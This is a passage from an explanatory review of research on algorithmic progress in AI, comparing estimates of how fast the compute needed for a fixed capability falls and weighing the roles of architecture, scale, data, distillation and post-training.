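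In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation of this kind to ImageNet results. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement in performance to better methods, 30 to 55 per cent to added compute and 10 to 30 per cent to added data.

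Ho and colleagues then did the same for language models. They collected over 400 models from about 200 papers, of which 231, from 2012 to 2023, had the necessary data. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection used for the same purpose. In their version of the scaling law, the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data both grow exponentially with time, t, in years:

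N_eff = N · e^(g_N · t)

D_eff = D · e^(g_D · t)

Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. The fitted values imply a g_N of about 0.06 and a g_D of about 0.90, for a total of 0.96. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every ln 2/0.96 years, or about 8.7 months. The published median, which allows for uncertainty in the fit, is 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This is equivalent to effective compute growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3.

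The estimate of total progress is more stable than the separate growth rates for the use of parameters and the use of data. Neither rate differs significantly from zero on its own, but when one is high in a repeated fit, the other is low. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from better use of data. Ho reports in his essay that small changes to the fitting routine sometimes shifted most of the estimated progress to parameters instead.

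The estimate also depends on the form of the equation. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions on models that they had left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, close to the main result, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to a factor of between 1.6 and 256 a year. Ho's later recalculation with updated data kept the main estimate at a factor of about 3 a year and widened its interval to between 1.5 and 64.

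Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the credit between methods and scale. The technique averages how much each factor reduces the predicted error over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets received 60 to 95 per cent of the credit, and better methods 5 to 40 per cent. Methods received about 41 per cent between a recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but only 7 per cent between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. They found no sign that progress in methods slowed after the transformer appeared, and think it more likely that the share fell because spending on compute grew faster than methods improved.

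"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" also estimated the transformer's contribution by letting its loss differ from that of the other architectures by a constant factor. The estimated compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress, with an interval from 3.3 to 46.

From 2014 to 2023, the central rate compounds to a factor of about 22,000. The data do not show a gain of even 10,000. Ho and colleagues point out that such a gain would be hard to observe, because early researchers never trained their models with anything like today's compute. The factor of 22,000 is therefore an extrapolation that assumes the gains are the same at every scale.

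### From many benchmarks to one scale

A score on one benchmark is of little use for tracking language models over many years, because good models soon reach the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores about 50 per cent when the two are equal. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. A second equation then links capability to compute:

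capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k separately from b, the study uses model families, in each of which one developer trained several sizes of model by the same recipe. Only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, had enough data, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

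The result is sensitive to k because the calculation divides by it. When k is small, added compute improves capability less, so the equation attributes more of the observed improvement to methods. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives an estimate of a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a factor of 20. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, their estimates range from 1 to 50. Two other ways of analysing the data gave central estimates of 10 and 20.

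On this scale, better methods and data would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year with compute held fixed. The frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, so methods and data would account for a little over half of the improvement, a larger share than Ho and colleagues found in text prediction up to 2023.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it covers | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
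| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language model benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Language model benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around Scher's guess of 20 |

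The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. Ho and colleagues measured pre-training alone, whereas Scher scored finished models, so better post-training raises his figure. Scher also measured how little compute later developers need to match an existing capability. Distillation makes this catching up easier, so his rate could greatly overstate progress at the frontier.

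All the studies of language models also rely on limited data. Often nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how much compute it took. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

Parker Whitfill raised a more damaging objection to the 2024 study. In its equation, the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if all laboratories were equally good at any moment. Because laboratories differ, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. If those with the best methods also have the most compute, the fit will attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute and understate progress in methods. If weaker laboratories spend heavily on compute to make up for poor methods, compute will look less useful than it is, and the estimate of progress will be too high. According to Ho's essay for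 Epoch AI, Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the published one, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If this refers to the exponential rate, methods would improve by a factor of about 1.1 a year instead of 2.7. But Whitfill's own estimate, published with Snodin and Becker in 2025, is about 3 a year, with an interval from 2 to 40, so he does not seem to consider the slowest case the most likely.

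Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so test scores can improve more than performance in ordinary use. Any study that relies on those scores will then overstate progress. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more caution, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks, though he admits he cannot quantify this.

Post-training is a bigger gap, because developers publish so little about its compute that none of the studies captures it fully. If a study counts the higher scores that post-training brings but leaves out the compute it used, the estimated rate is too high. If it leaves out both, as the 2024 study does deliberately, it misses a stage of training that has since become much more important.

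### Ten times a year, and a puzzle

In the 2026 essay, Ho himself estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, counting post-training and better data as well as better methods. His 80 per cent interval for that factor is 2 to 50. He stresses that this is a personal guess and that he might give a different one on another day.

Ho gives two main reasons for believing that the factor is at least several a year. The first is that different approaches all allow for rates of that size. This is weaker support than it seems because, as he says, the approaches share many of the same faults. The second is a direct comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, and GPT-3, from 2020. The newer model used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Ho used the scores of other GPT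 models to estimate how much extra compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, which works out to a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

Because the two models used nearly equal compute, that comparison relies less on the fit to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. It still depends on one benchmark and one pair of models. A rate of 2 to 5 is below Ho's central estimate of 10.

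Ho himself finds the higher rate, a factor of 10 a year, hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, are almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer methods should be about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that only some parts of the network process each token, and it handles attention and word order in newer ways. Ho doubts that such changes could account for a factor of a million.

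A lower rate would make the puzzle much smaller. At a factor of 2 a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, the gain over the same period is only about 60-fold, compared with nearly 10 billion-fold at the top, a factor of 50 a year. Ho suggests two ways a high rate could still be right. Much of the gain may have come from better data, or a few changes of method may have become far more valuable as training runs grew, as experiments that retrain old and new models suggest. He is not convinced that either explanation fully accounts for the numbers.

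### The price of answers

All these figures are for training. The price of using a model has fallen steeply too, but it also depends on things such as chip costs, the seller's profit margin and the number of tokens the model writes before it answers.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and colleagues, tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For frontier models, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the study uses open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so competition limits profit margins. It then removes the effect of cheaper hardware, a factor of about 1.3 a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate is 3.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

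That is close to the 2.7 for pre-training up to 2023, but the two numbers measure different things and need not move together. Developers often spend extra training compute on a small model to make its answers cheaper, so the price of answers can fall while the cost of training rises. By one estimate, cutting the compute per answer tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Unadjusted prices are even harder to interpret. A 2025 analysis at Epoch AI found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score.

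The dollar cost of training a network can fall without any improvement in the method, through cheaper cloud computing, better chips or fuller use of those chips. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which entrants cut the cost of training a network to a certain accuracy on ImageNet from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown themselves measured only a tenfold drop in the number of operations needed for that accuracy.

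### An estimate from October 2026

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined several of these results into a rate of improvement of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He gave half the weight to the price of answers on GPQA Diamond, because he wanted to know how much research AI systems could do with a fixed stock of computers. He split the other half equally among the 2024 study of language models, the 2022 study of image recognition, and the scale-independent part of the gain in a set of retraining experiments.

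The paper contains no new measurement of efficiency, and its average depends heavily on which sources it includes. The average leaves out the two highest estimates, 6 a year from the combined benchmarks and Scher's 16 to 60, but includes the retraining result of only 1.1 a year, which lowers it.

Tadepalli used the rate of efficiency progress in a model of whether AI research could keep accelerating through its own results, without growth in computing hardware or human staff. The acceleration continued in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he does not treat that share as a probability. The share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about this rate affected the results more than uncertainty about the model's five other inputs combined.

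## Experiments that retrain old and new methods side by side

Published results show a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, but they do not show how much each invention contributed or whether a small training run would have gained as much as a large one. To find out, researchers have trained models with old and new methods on the same data and compared them using the same measure of error.

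### One change at a time

In an ablation experiment, a researcher takes a modern network, swaps one component for its older equivalent and keeps everything else the same except the learning rate. Both versions train until they reach the same loss. If the version with the older part needs 1.5 times as much compute, the newer part has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. This method doesn't require guessing how much compute a company used, and differences in skill between laboratories don't affect the result. Each version needs its own learning rate, which controls the size of the optimizer's steps, because a rate that suits one version may ruin the other's training.

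Gundlach and colleagues used old and new methods to train versions of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17 |
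| Newer encoding of word order (rotary for sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network, not after it | 1.87 |
| Simpler form of that rescaling (RMSNorm for layer normalisation) | 1.09 |
| Different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight, for plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |

None of these changes improves efficiency by a factor of 2, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their individual gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the activation function, the rescaling, the word-order encoding and the schedule all at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the individual losses gives 3.55. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the measured gain was a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the individual gains.

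They explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts do not fit it, so testing it there would exaggerate the modern engine's advantage. Similarly, removing one component from a modern network can exaggerate what that component contributed, and multiplying the gains that separate papers report can exaggerate the total. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not far below the predicted 3.55.

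Gundlach and colleagues also include rough estimates from other papers for improvements they did not test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brings the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

### A gain that grows with compute

The ablations all used one small model. To see whether the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models in a range of sizes: the modern transformer (1.6 to 29 million parameters), a "retro" transformer with the four older components, and an LSTM (1.6 to 20.5 million parameters). They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text, and fitted the rest of the loss to a power of compute, C^-a. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the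 LSTM.

The LSTM's lower exponent means that it falls further behind as training runs grow. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute levels developers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77-fold. The 7.2-fold estimate from the published record relies on the assumption that the gain is the same at every scale.

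The other scale-dependent improvement in the study is the Chinchilla correction, the switch to increasing parameters and data at the same rate. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised favouring larger models over more data. Later researchers traced the error to experiments that used small models, did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and gave every run the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises to its full value.

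Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake without training anything. They took the Chinchilla scaling law as true, worked out the loss that a developer would get by following the older advice, and then found the compute with which the best division would reach the same loss. Their formula gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
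| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 7 |

With 10^23 FLOP, the older advice leads to a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the newer scaling law gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. At 10^19 FLOP the two methods give nearly the same answer, so small experiments could not have revealed the mistake.

The calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to fit the data badly. At the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the original constants give a gain of 3.7, while the corrected ones give about 2.4. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the older advice until 2022 and the newer advice afterwards. For many models, only the developer knows whether this is true.

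### The total of 3,360

At 2023 levels of compute, the reconstruction has three factors, whose product is about 3,360. Switching from LSTMs to transformers, still scaled by the older advice, contributes a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7, and all the improvements that are worth the same at every scale, including mixture of experts, together contribute 2.6.

The factors multiply, so they are easiest to compare as doublings. A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings. The transformer accounts for about 8.5 of them and the Chinchilla correction for 1.9, together 88 per cent of the total.

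The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. Other writers quote a different total for the reconstruction, such as the 21,400 in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which apparently comes from an earlier version of the study. That total nearly matched the 22,000 estimated from published models, so the explanation looked more complete than it does now.

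### How a single invention can look like yearly progress

The earlier comparison of two exponents, 0.15 and 0.20, shows why scale dependence confuses the historical estimates. The better method's gain was the cube root of C/C₀, where C₀ is the compute at which the two methods tie. Suppose developers adopt the better method in year 0, when C is 1,000 times C₀. After that they change only the amount of compute, which they quadruple each year.

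| Year | Compute used (C/C₀) | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over the method of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 63,000 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 400,000 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 2.6 million | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 256,000 | 16 million | 63 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 million | 100 million | 100 | 1 |

Someone who compares each year's model with the old method will see efficiency improve steadily, by about 60 per cent a year, even though researchers have invented nothing since year 0. Anyone who fits an equation in which methods improve with the date, at a rate that does not depend on compute, will attribute the rise to a stream of new ideas.

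Gundlach and colleagues get nearly the same rate from their own curves. They consider a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. The gain over an LSTM rises by 63 per cent a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays twofold. Both figures are correct, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the older method is named.

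### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformers in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The total of 3,360 applies to runs with nearly five orders of magnitude more compute. No one has trained an LSTM near that scale to check it.

The fitted curves match the small models very closely, but extrapolating them this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they also let the curves move at 10^16 FLOP, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In all these cases, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the gain. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a few scale-dependent changes dominate than for any particular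 total.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for both and confirmed that a second layer made the LSTM worse, but they could not test every setting at every model size. All the models used sequences of only 128 tokens, and the LSTM's gradients went back only 32 tokens. Longer texts might change the comparison in either direction, since attention would need more computation but would also have more context to use.

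Earlier experiments disagree about whether architecture affects the scaling exponent. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that exponents changed little between architectures or optimizers, and theorists have often argued that the exponent depends mainly on the data. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on recorded speech. The new results partly support both sides. The exponent barely differed between the retro and modern transformers and changed clearly only for the LSTM. If the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real and persists, it would multiply the efficiency gain by about 1.7 over five orders of magnitude of compute.

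Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed sorting inventions into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly in large runs. They put the transformer in the second group and estimated that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, based on the translation results its inventors published. In those results, the smaller transformer matched the best earlier single model with 1/23 of the compute, and the larger one matched a combination of several models with about 1/50. The paper attributes the transformer's advantage at scale mainly to parallel processing. But parallel processing saves time on the chips without reducing the number of arithmetic operations, so it cannot by itself explain a gap measured in FLOP.

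They also trained small language models at two sizes. The inventions they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Those they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and made little overall difference in the larger ones. This trend fits their theory, but the methods that need scale may never outperform the old ones, even in still larger models.

### Optimizers, and gains that shrink

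A method's gain can also shrink as models grow. The best-studied possible example is a group of optimizers meant to replace AdamW. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a matrix and transform the whole update at once. Published claims for various kinds of optimizers range from 1.4 to 2 times the speed of AdamW, and are sometimes higher.

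Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the final loss, and repeated this until no change helped. For the larger models, they extrapolated the best settings from smaller ones. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many claims of larger speedups had come from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting only the learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model.

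At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage of Muon and SOAP over AdamW fell to a factor of about 1.1, and the average score on a set of standard tests no longer improved. Wen and colleagues measured this advantage in training tokens, not operations. Even in a good implementation, the newer optimizers can add up to 10 per cent to the computation in each step, which would cancel most of a gain that small. Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the usual ratio of data to model size.

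*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) instead reports a steady gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, are scaled correctly with model size. When the researchers used a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at the largest size fell below 1.1. The decline that Wen and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from their settings, although they also tuned them carefully.

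Later tests on larger models went against the prediction that the gain disappears. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both optimizers consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train its large Kimi K2 model. But lower loss after pre-training does not guarantee a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pre-training data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with less data per parameter.

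This dispute is also a reason for caution about comparisons between the LSTM and the transformer. If a poor rule for adjusting settings can make Muon's advantage shrink with scale, a poor rule for LSTMs could make the transformer's advantage grow. Bad tuning probably doesn't explain all of the gap in exponents, because the gap is wide, but nobody has yet worked as hard on scaling LSTMs as several groups have on scaling AdamW and Muon.

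### Checking against GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat, a complete modern system, matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, while nanochat takes about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The cost has halved about every nine months, close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for compute.

The resemblance is misleading, because in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* Byrnes attributes only a factor of 5, or about 26 per cent a year, to the core learning method. He attributes more of the gain to data, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit and nanochat on carefully selected educational pages. The comparison uses tests of knowledge and reasoning, which educational pages teach best.

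Byrnes had to guess how much each change contributed because everything changed at once between GPT-2 and nanochat. A later controlled experiment supports his figure for the core method. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes training runs that combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24 times a year. Better data gave a considerably larger gain. The runs used about 50 times as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues' largest run, but still far less than frontier training runs.

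Neither result measures all the benefits of better methods. As Dwarkesh Podcast points out, much research on models went into making large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Small runs have few of these problems, so solving them barely improves the efficiency measured there.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026. That is more than a hundred times Byrnes's figure for the core method. They define algorithmic progress more broadly than he does, and training time also falls when chips get faster or a program uses them more fully, so further evidence is needed to show that FLOP also fell 700-fold.

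### If compute grows more slowly

Scale dependence matters most for forecasts in which compute growth slows. In the worked example, effective compute measured against the old method grew about 6.3-fold a year, with a factor of 4 coming from more compute and 1.6 from using the same method on a larger scale. If developers stopped buying chips, the 1.6 would drop to 1 at once. A forecaster who attributed it to better methods might wrongly expect it to continue.

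Researchers did keep finding improvements, so the real drop would be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' results as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Most of the small-scale progress still comes from one invention, the transformer. The factor of 2.6 from scale-independent improvements is only about 9 per cent a year over the 11 years to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that the next large gain may depend on a new architecture.

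Forethought accepts that this is the natural reading but sees a case for the opposite one. If each increase in compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the methods available at 10^32 FLOP may be more numerous and more powerful than those at 10^27. If compute stopped growing only at that level, researchers could still have many new methods to find, and the slow progress of small models in the past would be a poor guide. This supports wider uncertainty more than a higher estimate, because there is no evidence yet about what such methods would be.

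A slowdown would also make some improvements harder to discover, since their benefits can be hard to see in small runs. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would noticeably outperform LSTMs at today's scale. Developers with the most compute would therefore find such methods first, as well as gain the most from them.

The same reasoning affects proposals to limit AI development. One proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, partly because its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer than they expect, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. A plan that restricted research but let compute grow would become harder to sustain, because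 the added compute would make better methods more valuable and easier to find.

All of this evidence concerns pre-training. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends on scale too, because a model must solve some problems unaided before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving early. No one has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training changes with scale. Measuring it would be difficult because the result also depends on the data and all earlier training.

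## Gains from better data and from post-training

Most of the retraining experiments compare methods on a fixed body of text, and all of them stop at the end of pre-training. They therefore leave out the gains from better training data and from further training once a model has learned to predict text. Developers have spent heavily on both in recent years.

### Filtering and rewriting the training text

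A raw copy of the web contains spam, menus, broken text and many duplicate pages. Developers extract the readable text, remove the duplicates and use simple rules to discard obvious junk. For newer datasets, they also use a classifier, a small model trained to predict which of the remaining pages would most improve a language model's performance, and keep only the pages that score well.

The best public estimate of the gain from better data comes from the experiment that combined model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a classifier selected from a far larger scrape. At 10^19 FLOP, Dwarkesh Podcast reports a compute-equivalent gain of 12 from the better datasets, compared with 3.7 from the better recipes.

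The two gains overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but changing both the recipe and the dataset produced only a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

The gain from better data also depends on the test. The experiment used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse on them than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with these questions. Different data would have done better on a programming test.

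Larger models may gain less from strict filtering. A small model has little capacity, so each bad page harms its performance, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same web crawl, so the gains from better filtering must eventually run out.

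Developers can get more out of a limited stock of text by having a language model rewrite it. The model might turn a rambling web page into a clear explanation, or into questions with worked answers. It can also write new material, called synthetic data. The model's mistakes can end up in the training set, so synthetic data works best when a program can check it. In one method that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, models write programming puzzles and solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and only the correct ones become training examples. The extra training took about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of how far synthetic data can replace fresh text in the largest runs.

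### Distillation

In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. A smaller model, the student, then trains to match those probabilities, which contain more information than the single token that came next. If the teacher gives "sofa" 50 per cent and "couch" 40 per cent, the student learns from one sentence that both words fit. The student can also train on text the teacher generated, which works even if the student's developer has no access to the teacher's probabilities.

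An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. This is a more than 30-fold gain only if BERT, which served as the teacher, has already been trained. Anyone who had to train BERT first would have used about 103 per cent of BERT's compute and ended up with a slightly worse model.

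A company can avoid the cost of training a teacher model by distilling another company's model, but the company with the best model has no better one to distill. Distillation also makes good models cheaper to run. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that distillation is the main reason the price of answers has fallen, because each time the best models improve, their small copies also improve and exceed levels of performance that used to require a large model.

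The leading developer can still use its own model as a teacher by letting it work on a problem at length, or try it many times, and then training it to produce the best results directly. The student can then do better than the teacher would have in a single quick attempt. The improvement comes from the extra work and the selection of good answers, and training the student on those answers only preserves it. A company's best product may also have learned from a larger model that is less useful in other ways. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, learned partly from GPT-4.5.

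### The case that most progress is progress in data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit methods with gains that came from data. He notes that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much like the tests people use to compare models. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

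He also cites spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. These developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and sample answers for the abilities they want their models to learn.

Millidge admits that his case rests on experience in the field, not detailed measurements. He proposed training models with the methods of 2022 and of 2025 on the data of each year, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. He expected the data to contribute more. In a similar experiment by Dwarkesh Podcast, it did, though only in small models.

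Ho doubts that data explains all the progress, because some studies that compare published models try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. If copying from better models were the main cause, their estimates should have been much lower. This objection is stronger against distillation than against Millidge's wider claim, because a study that excludes distilled models still includes the benefits of filtering and expert-written material. Synthetic data is also hard to exclude completely, because developers reveal so little about their training sets.

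The estimated 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is harder to attribute to better data. The estimate is based on how well models predict a fixed set of ordinary texts, and training on exam questions should help little with that. Better data is therefore a more convincing explanation for rising benchmark scores than for the older gains in text prediction. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his February 2026 essay even though training compute grew little. Better data explains that improvement, but scale-dependent methods can't, because their extra gains come with larger training runs.

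If Millidge is right, progress depends partly on how many tasks someone will pay experts to cover. He sees the need for so much specially made training data as a sign that models still lack an essential ability to learn, and it led him to expect human-level AI slightly later.

### Human ratings and other early techniques

A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions. Developers traditionally made such models useful in three steps:

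1. People write good responses to a range of requests, and the model trains on them.
2. The model writes several responses to each of many new requests, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
3. The model responds to further requests, the reward model scores the results, and reinforcement learning makes responses with high scores more likely.

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 0.31 per cent as much compute as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tasks, but found no gain on many standard benchmarks. The figure for following instructions is so high mainly because extra pre-training improves that skill only slightly.

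Their estimates for other techniques are lower:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Learning to use a web browser | over 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
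| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Writing 100 solutions and letting a second model choose | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

According to Ho's summary of the review, single techniques usually give a gain of 5 to 30. All the figures date from 2023 or earlier and come from other researchers' published results. Many are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues could often say only that the improved model beat a larger one. They could not tell how much the techniques would achieve together, and the gains from techniques that address the same weakness will overlap. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their standard training, so a new model would gain less from them than the table shows.

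### Reasoning training

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first well-known model to get most of its improvement from reasoning training. In Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, each round of training works roughly like this:

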